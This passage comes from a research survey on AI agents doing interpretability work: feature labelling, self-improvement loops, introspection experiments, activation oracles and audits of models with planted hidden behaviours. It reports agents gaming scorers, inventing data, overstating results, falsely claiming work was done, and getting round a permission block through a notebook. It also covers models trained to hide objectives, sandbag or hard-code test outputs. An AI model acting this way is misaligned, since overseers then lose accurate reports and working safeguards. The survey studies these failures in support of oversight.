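The experts may have scored badly because their labels were more careful. For one feature, Delphi's label was "so far", which scored 97.5% on detection, while the human label also covered "thus far" and "to date" and scored 59%. More than 98% of a feature's activations are weaker than the top-ranked ones, and they often follow a messier pattern. A label that describes these weaker activations needs qualifications, which the language model doing the scoring had trouble applying.

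The agent learned from the scores it received as it worked. In one run it rephrased a label 45 times in a row to gain two percentage points, without running another experiment. It rarely used steering, which could have revealed the features that affect the next word, because steering didn't raise its score. A simple script that tried several labeling strategies and kept the label with the highest score beat both Delphi and the agent.

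The study is small and relies on the researchers' own view that the human labels were better. Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model, did the scoring, and a more capable model might handle detailed labels better. Parkhamchuk and Payne also suspect that many SAE features have no clear meaning that fits in one sentence. Still, the problem is likely to affect oversight more than model improvement, because someone using a feature to watch for deception needs to know about the weaker activations too.

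Agents can at least gather evidence that these scores leave out. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes an agent that examines the texts that activate a feature, then intervenes on the feature to see how the model's output changes. The agent revises its explanation until it fits both kinds of evidence.

Another way to evaluate an agent is to check whether it reproduces published findings. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave an agent six circuits that people had already analysed and asked it to explain what each component did. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, made about 14 tool calls per component. Its explanations often matched the published ones, but so did those of a baseline that received a fixed set of results and answered in one step.

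The published explanations were unreliable for grading the agent's answers. Earlier researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. Claude had also memorised at least one circuit, which completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and could list its heads without running an experiment. The agent still relied partly on its experiments, since its accuracy fell sharply when the researchers replaced most of the results with noise.

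Haklay and colleagues therefore proposed a test that needs no answer key. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. They measured the change for every pair of heads in a circuit, separately for the weights that decide where a head looks and the weights that decide what it copies, and averaged the two. This gives a distance between heads, which they used to score the agent's groups:

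score for one head = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the head's average distance from the others in its group, and b is its average distance from the nearest other group. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, the score is 0.5. A negative score suggests that the head is in the wrong group. Across five circuits, random groups averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, the agent's between −0.13 and 0.07, and the published groups between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent therefore found some structure, but less than the experts did. The test checks only the grouping, so an agent could group the heads correctly and still misdescribe what they do.

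Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, considers interpretability a "dream problem" for research agents because the experiments run on a computer and interventions can test causal claims. The bottleneck is now reviewing the results, which people have to do, and Tan argues that automation won't advance the field until AI can do some of the reviewing. With Xiaoyan Bai and Ari Holtzman, Tan is building MechEvalAgent, which checks whether an agent followed its plan, whether another agent can reproduce its results, and whether the findings hold in new settings. It has caught agents claiming to have disabled components that their code left active. Tan admits that nobody yet knows how to evaluate MechEvalAgent itself.

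*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agent configurations on 20 tasks that required finding and using SAE features. The best agents came close to the expert baseline at finding features that distinguish a concept from similar ones, but they were much worse at using features to steer a model's output, the skill they would need to change a model.

White-box tools may not help the agents much. Barez and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which agents gained no clear advantage from activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. An agent that only asks a model questions can also produce explanations that predict the model's behaviour.

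### Where research agents fail

Goodfire's researchers used an agent called Scribe for several months in 2025. When they gave it a model of DNA and asked it to find interesting features, it rediscovered one that people had already described in a paper. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* also describes three kinds of mistake:

- **Taking shortcuts.** When an agent couldn't download a dataset, it invented data that showed the expected trend.
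- **Exaggerating weak results.** Agents might highlight the one input in a hundred that worked, or describe a poor score as a meaningful signal.
- **Believing bugs.** An agent with a programming error could get 100% accuracy and report it as a breakthrough.

Agents running experiments have no equivalent of software tests for checking whether an experiment is finished or its conclusion is right. Goodfire added a second agent to criticise the first, sometimes while the experiment was still running. In one case, GPT-5 found an error in code written by Claude Sonnet 4. People still had to check the results, which Goodfire called the main bottleneck to running more experiments.

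According to Goodfire, unchecked experiments do less damage than unchecked software because researchers can ignore a doubtful result and continue with related work. But if an agent used that result to change a model and then studied the changed model, researchers could no longer ignore it, because later findings would depend on it.

When permission settings blocked a command to install software, agents also got around the restriction by running the same command through the notebook Goodfire had given them for experiments. Goodfire expects many of these failures to disappear as models improve, and the models it used are now more than a year old. The agents' optimism about their results may last longer, since a better agent could also describe a weak result more convincingly.

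### Silico

Goodfire began offering a research agent to other companies in April 2026 as part of its Silico platform. Goodfire says the agent plans and runs experiments, reports the results and learns over time. Users can ask why a model made a prediction, look for faults such as undertraining, or find out which changes to the data, training objective or architecture might help.

Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, said in *Thinking in Silico*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that a subscription costs $1,000 a month and pays for about five to ten autonomous experiments a week. Among the users he named, Baseten is studying how to compress the keys and values that a model stores during attention, and Prime Intellect is automating post-training. Another user's model had started every answer with the same token after a reinforcement learning run, and editing the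 weights restored some variety without repeating the run. During a one-day event at Goodfire, staff reportedly removed half the parameters from some models without reducing their performance.

These are the vendor's claims, and the podcast's notes include no measurements to support them. Balsam says that Silico does better research than an ordinary coding agent because Goodfire's researchers wrote their own judgement into its instructions, but the notes don't compare the two agents on the same problem with the same budget. Failed training runs would be a good place to start testing, because rescuing one would save a company money.

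People still direct the work. Balsam compares the user to a professor supervising a hundred graduate students. He thinks interpretability has become good at reading models but not at reorganising them, just as a programmer might understand an old codebase without knowing how to clean it up. He calls steering a kind of "cheating" because it proves that a mechanism matters without producing a model that works properly on its own.

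### Tools for machine readers

Most of the tools these agents use were designed for people. In *Agentic-iModels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had coding agents design tools for other agents to read. The experiment used statistical models that predict a number from a table of data, so it doesn't involve the internals of neural networks.

Each model prints a description of itself, such as

y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01

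A language model then answers questions using only this text. For example, it might have to predict y when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0, where the correct answer is 5.97. The share of questions it answers correctly is the interpretability score of the model described in the text. A coding agent repeatedly edited the described model's code, measured that model's accuracy on 65 datasets and its interpretability score on 43 questions, and used the results to plan the next edit. The researchers kept another 157 questions for the final test.

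The agents found models that scored well on both measures. One of them, HingeEBM, was nearly as accurate as TabPFN, the most accurate existing model in the comparison. GPT-4o answered 71% of the final questions correctly from HingeEBM's description and 17% from TabPFN's.

Singh and colleagues tested whether the new models help with real analysis by giving ten of them to four data-science agents. The agents worked on 13 datasets, each with a research question that experts had already analysed. Average scores rose by between 8% for the strongest agent and 73% for the weakest. When the prompt recommended an existing package in the same words, scores changed by less than 4%, so the prompt's emphasis doesn't explain the improvement. A limitation is that a language model, GPT-4o, graded the analyses.

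Some of the coding agents cheated by writing the answers to the 43 questions into the model's description. The researchers could detect this because scores fell on held-out questions.

A description that works for an AI agent may be less useful to a human overseer. HingeEBM prints one slope for each input but makes its predictions with a more complicated function. The slopes are a good summary for answering typical questions, but they could mislead someone looking for the unusual input on which the model fails. In eight of the ten models that Singh and colleagues examined closely, the agent had optimised the display separately from the predictor.

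The models also had features that would help people, such as short equations and small tables. Singh and colleagues didn't test them on human readers, so the size of any gap between human and AI readers is unknown. They suggest extending the method to tools for causal interventions. If agents designed tools for reading neural networks in this way, the best output for an agent might be a long list of numbers that no person could follow. People would then have to trust an AI system's summary of it.

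### How much of the design loop runs without people

A full loop for improving a model through interpretability has five steps: interpret the model, propose a change, retrain the model, verify the gain, and repeat with the improved version. AI systems have carried out each of these steps, but not all in the same experiment.

In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) automated the steps from interpreting a model to measuring an improvement. A person sets the goal, and agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 form hypotheses, run experiments and check the conclusions. In one case they studied how models handle false beliefs. A model that has learned that the 2026 World Cup final is in New Jersey may answer "Los Angeles" after reading that James believes the final is there. When asked what James believes, it may make the opposite mistake and answer "New Jersey".

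Mechanist found separate attention heads for the two kinds of question. In the open model Pythia-1B, disabling one head reduced accuracy on questions about another person's belief from 86% to 34% but hardly changed the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Mechanist then built a probe that identified the kind of question and strengthened the matching heads while the model ran. This produced net gains of 15.3%, 8.8% and 3.5% in models with 410 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, respectively. Adding a hint to the prompt produced gains of no more than 3.1%.

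This is one of the clearest cases of an agent using a finding about a model's internals to improve the model's performance. But Pythia models aren't trained to follow instructions, so prompting is a weak baseline, and the gain shrank as the models got larger. Mechanist also left the weights unchanged.

The published system that seems closest to a full loop is EvalRx. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *EvalRx*, describe how it finds a pattern in a model's errors, writes down a hypothesis and a test before running the test, and then looks for a repair. It tries changes to the prompt first, then to the surrounding software, then to activations, and finally to the weights. It accepts a repair only if four conditions hold:

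1. The test supported the diagnosis.
2. The repair improves the target behaviour by more than a minimum amount on new cases.
3. Any harm to other behaviour stays within a limit.
4. The kind of repair is one that people have allowed.

Accuracy improved for all 12 combinations of model family and input type (text, images or audio), by an average of 5.8 percentage points. One small model misread charts, so EvalRx had it transcribe each chart and then look again at enlarged parts of it. The model's accuracy rose from 49.2% to 79.7%.

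Much of this improvement may not require reading a model's internals. EvalRx can use activations and attention when they are available, but the three repairs that Liu and colleagues describe in detail changed prompts or software. On a word-sorting task, accuracy rose by 16 points for a Gemini model whose weights are not public.

EvalRx could also improve accuracy without a confirmed diagnosis. On a set of audio questions, its tests rejected one hypothesis and left two undecided, but accuracy still rose from 43.0% to 60.2% after it tried a repair. Liu and colleagues have not yet compared diagnosis with a direct search for repairs on the same budget, so we can't tell how much the diagnoses contributed.

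Systems that choose changes by their results already retrain models automatically. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes agents that edit training code, launch runs, read the scores and plan the next change without human intervention during the search. One agent traced a slowdown to the software that computes attention, but this was a diagnosis of the code rather than of what the network had learned. ASI-Arch, the architecture search described earlier, also trained and compared its own designs.

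| System | Interprets the model | Proposes a change | Retrains | Verifies the gain | Repeats on the improved model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanist | Yes, from internals | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| EvalRx | Yes, internals optional | Yes | Only with human approval | Yes | Planned but not tested |
| Specialist agents | No, uses code and scores | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Zhang and Li's Recursive Self-Editing repeated the process with each improved model, editing the weights directly instead of retraining. The total gain was small. EvalRx accepted at most one repair per model and task, so Liu and colleagues don't know whether several repairs would add up or interfere.

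Combining the existing systems looks feasible, at least for small models that take little compute to retrain. An agent like Mechanist could pass its findings to agents that edit training code, and the combined system could use EvalRx's conditions to choose which new models to keep. EvalRx requires a human to approve changes to the weights, but this is a rule rather than a technical limit. A developer could remove it, and the automatic tests would then be the only check on each new version.

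## Experiments on models that report on their own internals

The agents in the previous section studied models from outside, with tools that work on any network. A model might know more about itself than an outsider can learn with those tools, because its own activations directly affect what it writes. Researchers call this advantage privileged access, and Barez and colleagues list it among the core hypotheses of interpretability. An AI with privileged access could find its own faults sooner than an equally capable AI studying it from outside, while an AI without it would have no advantage over anyone else who had a copy of its weights.

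A model's description of itself is poor evidence of whether it can report on its own internals. Training data contains many accounts of how language models work, so a model can correctly call itself a transformer without using any information about its current state. A better test is to change that state in a known way and check whether the description changes with it.

### Concept injection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran this test on Claude models. Anthropic first published the work in 2025. The procedure is a form of steering:

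1. The model reads "Tell me about bread." Lindsey records the activations just before the answer and subtracts the average for other words, which leaves a vector for "bread".
2. A new prompt explains that researchers can inject "thoughts" into the model, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. Lindsey adds the vector at one layer while the model reads the question and writes its answer.

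A correct report had to be coherent, claim that the model had detected something, name the right concept, and make the claim before using the word for that concept. The last condition matters because a steered model tends to talk about the concept, and could then infer what had happened from its own answer. One trial didn't count because the model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, and only then reported something odd.

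Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. None of the released models reported an injection in 100 trials without one, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, but among the other models success didn't closely follow general ability. Opus 4 and 4.1 are now more than a year old, so the success rate may be different in current models.

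The concept vectors didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, which rules out a general bias towards agreeing. But the prompt had warned the model that someone might have tampered with it, which wouldn't happen with a real fault, and this warning helped a lot. When Lindsey left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the injection.

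Another experiment tested whether Opus 4.1 uses its earlier activations without being told to. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the conversation as though the model had said it, then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into its activations before the inserted word, the model accepted the word as intentional. It had apparently used its earlier activations to judge its own intentions, so altering them could easily make it claim a word it hadn't chosen.

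An outside observer with access to the activations could detect an injection much better than the model can, by running the same prompt on an unaltered copy and subtracting one set of activations from the other. At the layer of the injection, the difference would be the injected vector. Concept injection therefore tests whether a model has any access to its own state, but not whether this access is better than an outsider's.

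### An alarm without a location

Outside researchers can't alter Claude's activations, so they repeated the experiment on open-weight models. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At its best layer, Qwen reported detecting an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers, with no false alarms in 30 control trials. It named the right concept no more than 13.9% of the time at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The wrong guesses were unrelated to the injected concepts, whereas a model with a faint impression of "bread" might be expected to guess "rice" or "oven". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is.

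Some of the detections may still come from a tendency to say yes to strange questions. At one setting where detection seemed strong, the injected Qwen model also claimed in 29% of answers to feel as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it did either of these, so this tendency is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

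Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) asked in *Can LLMs Introspect?* whether models can tell an altered activation from an odd prompt. They added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept, but left its activations alone. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern of detecting injected thoughts with few false alarms, but both also reported injected thoughts when only the prompt had changed. Given a third option, "the text was manipulated", the models still couldn't reliably separate the two cases.

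A result from Lederman and Mahowald complicates this explanation. They made Qwen and Llama appear to have said "Bread." instead of "Ok." before the question, and neither model claimed an injection unless there was one. Odd text is not always enough to make a model claim an injection, though an instruction to be obsessed with bread probably disturbs a model's activations more than one misplaced word does.

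Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel also argue that real introspection requires a model to represent facts about its own representations. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a vector became unusually long would pass the detection test without this self-knowledge. This objection matters less for self-improvement, since a fault detector is useful however it works. The confusion between a changed prompt and a changed network is a bigger problem, because the two need different repairs.

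A specific mechanism seems to underlie the model's ability to detect injections. Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced it in Gemma 3 27B. One group of features normally pushes the model to answer "No" when asked whether it detects an injection. An injection activates features in earlier layers that suppress this group. In the open model OLMo, the ability first appeared after training on preferred and rejected answers with DPO. Before that, OLMo claimed detections at least as often without an injection as with one.

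Models also seem to have more of this ability than ordinary prompting reveals. When Macar and colleagues removed Gemma's refusal direction, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Training a single added vector raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points with no increase in false alarms. Prompts have less predictable effects. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a document with relevant information about introspection improved accuracy for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model but lowered it from 75.2% to 37.9% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Developers who wanted better self-reports would probably have to train models to produce them.

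### Training a model to explain itself

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tried this and compared the results with those of other models. They kept a target model fixed and fine-tuned "explainer" models, including a copy of the target, to reproduce the answers of existing interpretability tools. The explainers learned three tasks:

- **Describing a feature.** Given a direction that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the explainer should write something like "city names".
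- **Predicting an intervention.** The target reads "Paris is the capital of", but with some activations copied from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer predicts whether the answer changes, and to what.
- **Predicting the effect of a hint.** The target answers a multiple-choice question that ends with "Hint: B". The explainer predicts whether the answer would change without the hint.

The target model for the first task was Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how closely the explainers' descriptions of SAE features matched reference labels. It also shows how well their descriptions of whole activation vectors, which they had not seen in training, predicted real activations. Both scores are out of 100.

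| Explainer | Match with reference labels | Prediction for whole vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (copy of the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| No explainer, label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The copy of the target beat Qwen and the much larger 70-billion-parameter Llama, but Llama-3-8B, the previous release, did as well as the copy. Li and colleagues suggest that performance depends on how similar the explainer's activations are to the target's. Results from the 70-billion-parameter model support this. Its vectors have a different length from the target's, so it needed a learned matrix to translate the target's activations into its own. It scored only 12.6 on whole vectors when the matrix started out random, but 33.8 when the matrix was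 first trained to align the two models' activations. At least part of a different model's disadvantage therefore comes from translating the activations, and better engineering can reduce it.

For the other two tasks, the target was Qwen3-8B. Its copy predicted the exact result of an intervention in 64.0% of cases, compared with 54.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. On the hint task, the copy scored 83.4% and Llama 58.1%. Without training, Qwen scored only 5.0% and 8.9% respectively, so its ability to explain itself came mostly from training.

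Self-explanation also needed fewer examples. With 0.8% of the training features, the copy of Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final score on reference labels and 89% of its final score on whole vectors. Qwen, whose final scores were lower, reached only 35% and 46% of them. This could save money where good labels are expensive. An explainer handles one feature at a time, so it doesn't need the complete self-model that a commenter on the 2023 post thought impossible.

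The training answers come from outside tools, so the explainer mainly learns to imitate analyses that researchers can already run. Running the intervention gives the exact result and takes about as much compute as running the model once more, while the explainer's prediction was wrong more than a third of the time. Qwen's advantage on hints may also have little to do with reading internals, because a copy of Qwen can answer the question itself and check its own response to the hint, while Llama has to predict how a different model would respond.

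Models can simulate themselves in this way only for short answers. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to predict their own behaviour, and found that a model could do this better than another model trained on the same record of its behaviour. But models often failed when the property they had to predict depended on a long response, which they probably can't simulate before starting to write. They also had no advantage in predicting whether a user's hints would sway them, and the training didn't clearly improve other kinds of self-knowledge. An AI improving its research ability would most need to predict its behaviour over thousands of tokens, where this sort of self-knowledge would help least.

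### Turning activations into text

An activation oracle answers questions about a model's activations in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made one by fine-tuning a copy of the target model. The oracle receives a question, such as "Is this statement true?", preceded by some placeholder tokens. After the second layer, the system adds one of the target's activation vectors, v, to the oracle's own activation at each placeholder, h:

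new h = h + |h| × v / |v|

The bars stand for a vector's length. If h has length 10 and v has length 50, the system shrinks v to length 10 before adding it, so that a large activation doesn't overwhelm the oracle.

The oracle trained on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about the instructions the target had received, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and guessing up to 20 tokens before or after the place the activations came from. Training took only 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor for a target with 8 billion parameters.

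Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret. In one set, each model gave hints about a word but never said it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. It matched or beat every other method on three of four such tests of hidden knowledge or behaviour. The oracles' training data included no activations from the secret-keeping models.

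Outside these tests the oracles did much worse. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, judged about half of the answers in one experiment too vague to be useful. Others were specific but wrong, such as an answer about the letters in "BANANA" for a problem about arranging plates. They also describe a problem they call text inversion. The oracle was trained extensively to predict nearby words, so it may reconstruct the text and answer from that. A language model that reads the text would then do just as well.

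To control for this, they gave a model either a complete problem or one missing a necessary fact. They then found phrases that appeared in its reasoning on both, such as "That means we only need to", so that the words were identical but the model's knowledge of the problem differed. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing fact.

Another test was closer to diagnosing a fault. Reasoning models sometimes stop, write "Wait", and correct themselves, and Jakkli and colleagues asked the oracle why a model was about to do this. About 10% of the answers were correct and specific, but only about 5% of the total remained after they removed cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text. The oracle was better at detecting mild steering, which it did before the model's writing visibly changed.

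Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, fixed some of these problems. Their most useful change was to train on questions about what a model would write next, chosen to be hard to answer from the text so far. Oracles also explained backtracking better when they saw activations from 50 tokens instead of one. The new oracles were less vague but still hallucinated often. On the secret-word task, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues asked ten times and accepted only words that at least eight answers agreed on, 94.3% of the accepted words were right, but only 19.4% of cases produced an accepted word.

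Oracles need someone to ask the right question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed that requirement. Their system has two language models, both of which start as copies of the target. One turns an activation vector into a few short paragraphs, and the other tries to reconstruct the vector from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards text that allows an accurate reconstruction:

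score = 1 − (reconstruction error / variance of the activations)

The systems scored 0.6 to 0.8, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. Before this training, both models practised on summaries written by Claude, because in some early runs without this step, the models learned to communicate in unreadable text.

An accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that every sentence in the text is true. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the system named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. False claims of this kind were common, and training didn't make them rarer. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. These checks cover only claims about the text that the model was reading. Claims about its plans or beliefs are harder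 to verify, although researchers can test some of them by intervening.

For example, the system's text suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 had already planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the text to describe a mouse, converted both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

### Similar models know as much

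Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders both begin as copies of the target, but this doesn't settle whether a copy has an advantage. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) asked 21 open models about grammar and about which word was likely to come next, then compared the answers with the probabilities the models actually gave to the relevant text. If a model has privileged access, its answers should predict its own probabilities better than another model's answers do, even when the two models have nearly identical knowledge. They found no such advantage. The models were smaller and older than today's best, but this strict comparison would be just as useful for new ones.

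In another kind of experiment, researchers derive labels from a model's activations and ask the model to predict them from a few examples. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel showed that success often doesn't require access to the activations. One such study tested whether a model relied more on what it had learned in training or on a false statement in the prompt, such as that Rome is the capital of France. Llama-3-70B predicted the strength of its trained belief, sorted into three levels, with 46% accuracy. A simple classifier that saw only the words "France" and "Rome" achieved 50%. In a different task, when the labels no longer followed the meaning of the text, accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label.

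A model can even be worse at reading its own internals than a related model is. *When activation oracles learn not to read* describes fine-tuned models whose own oracles couldn't name a particular concept, while an oracle built from the original model could. Fine-tuning had given each model and its oracle the same blind spot. The information was still present in the fine-tuned oracle's middle layers, but later layers failed to turn it into the right word, and the oracle usually gave a wrong answer with high confidence.

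A reader model's similarity to the target therefore explains more of the results than whether it is the target. This matters for oversight because developers can copy a model or keep an earlier version, train it to read activations, and control how it is used. An AI that studies itself would have little advantage over such a model. Overseers would still need more than one reader model, since a copy may share the blind spots they are looking for.

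### From a report to a redesign

Manheim's "hyper-introspection" has three levels: access to the model's internals, a diagnosis of a mistake, and a proposed change. Models can already get access, mostly through ordinary tools. For example, Qwen3.5 27B could read the weights and activations of a copy of itself in a Python session. Models' access without tools is much weaker, and the best evidence for it is that some models sometimes notice an injected concept.

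Diagnosis with tools has worked in a few cases. The same Qwen model found a matrix that researchers had deliberately damaged. Another case involved an unplanned fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Text from the autoencoder showed that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker long before it replied, even without an obvious clue. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original languages. They searched the data and found such examples.

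None of the self-report experiments asked a model to find a fault in its weights, which would be a large step beyond what they tested. An injected concept is a single vector at a known layer, whereas poor performance at research could come from many matrices at once. An activation also contains the result of a computation without showing which weights produced it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't show how representations combine across layers or what algorithm a model uses.

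Models have also proposed changes, but through measurement and trial rather than introspection. Qwen used statistics and test scores to edit a copy of itself, and several of the edits failed. Even a correct diagnosis may not be enough to produce a better design. Once researchers know that translated prompts have untranslated answers, the repair is fairly obvious. But H3's designers knew that state-space models were bad at recall, and they still had to invent a layer with better recall and train it to compare it with the alternatives.

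## Tests of how much interpretability helps people oversee AI

The untranslated answers in Claude's training data were found because the model replied in the wrong language. Overseers also need to find faults that have no obvious symptom, including ones that a model conceals. Researchers can test whether interpretability tools help with this by planting faults in models and checking whether auditors who have the tools find more of them than auditors who don't. Neither group is told what the faults are.

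### The auditing game

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, earning high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and then trained it to conceal this. Four teams of people investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective. Also in 2025, Jordan Taylor and colleagues ran an exercise in which the task was to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Black-box access, which shows only a model's inputs and outputs, wasn't enough to identify them.

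Games with human players reveal little about individual tools because the teams differ in skill and nobody can play again after learning the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) instead used AI agents, which can start from the same point as often as researchers like. One agent could chat with the model from the 2025 game, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Like MAIA, it tended to fixate on its first hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

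In one investigation, the agent hypothesized from the model's internals that the model recommended bottled water too often. It then asked the model for advice about a trip to Switzerland, and the model confirmed the hypothesis by telling it to pack bottled water. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and the search of the training data were both key to winning the game. However, Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

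Two other agents relied on the models' behaviour. One wrote tests for a given trait, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the trait from models without it. The other held hundreds of conversations at once and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

Outside auditors rarely have a model's training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents their natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into text, and had them investigate the same model as in the 2025 game. These agents did better than the baselines and could succeed without the training data. They still needed access to the model's internals, which a company may be equally unwilling to share.

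### AuditBench

Testing a tool on a single model can't show whether it works in general. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models by planting each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. Some behaviours are obvious, such as flattering every user. Others appear only in certain situations, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

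Sheshadri and colleagues trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the intended behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents describing a model that behaves this way. They then trained all the models not to confess. Half of them learned only by imitating evasive answers. The rest were trained with KTO, a stronger method that also used confessions as examples of what to avoid.

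The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and at the end of a run it listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any of the ten was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. Three of the black-box tools work like this:

- **Prefilling.** The agent writes the first words of the model's answer, and the model has to continue from there.
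- **User sampling.** The model writes the user's next message instead of its own.
- **Text completion.** The model continues a piece of plain text outside the chat format.

Each of the three also came in a version with a helper, a second language model that wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results. The white-box tools included SAEs, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. The table shows the success rates across all the models for the tools with an overall figure:

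| Extra tool | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion with helper | Black-box | 58.0% |
| User sampling with helper | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with helper | Black-box | 51.6% |
| None (chat only) | Black-box | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without helper | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

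The best black-box tools therefore beat the white-box ones overall. How much the white-box tools helped depended on how the model had been trained. The next table gives the average for the five white-box tools, compared with chat alone:

| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | Effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation only | +6.7 points |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
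| Conversations | Imitation only | Less than 1 point |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

In the first row, the average rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. Steering towards honesty was 11 points worse than chat alone on these models, so the other four white-box tools must have averaged about 51%. That is a useful gain, but text completion with a helper reached 86.6% on the same models. Text completion suits these models well because they learned their behaviour from documents and may simply continue such a document. The model in the 2025 game had also learned from documents, which may be one reason interpretability did well there.

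On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and with KTO, nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

Access to internals helped the agent investigate models that expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. On one version of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. With SAEs, it saw features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools that had helpers. No white-box tool helped it find the behaviour of praising Anthropic's researchers. The models revealed that behaviour when they had to write the user's side of the conversation, because they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

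The agent often failed to use good evidence from its tools. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. SAEs found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty created false leads for the agent, because the steered models admitted to faults they didn't have. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for when a tool performs well in its own tests but doesn't help an agent reach the right conclusion.

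The comparison between white-box and black-box tools is uneven. Without a helper, prefilling, user sampling and text completion were no better than chat, so their whole advantage came from the helper. The SAEs and activation oracles had no helper to choose prompts. They read activations from 50 generic prompts, which might never bring up the relevant subject. A fairer test would let a helper choose the prompts for both kinds of tool. The agent, Haiku 4.5, is also a small model, and a more capable one might use more of the evidence.

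### What internals added to safety assessments

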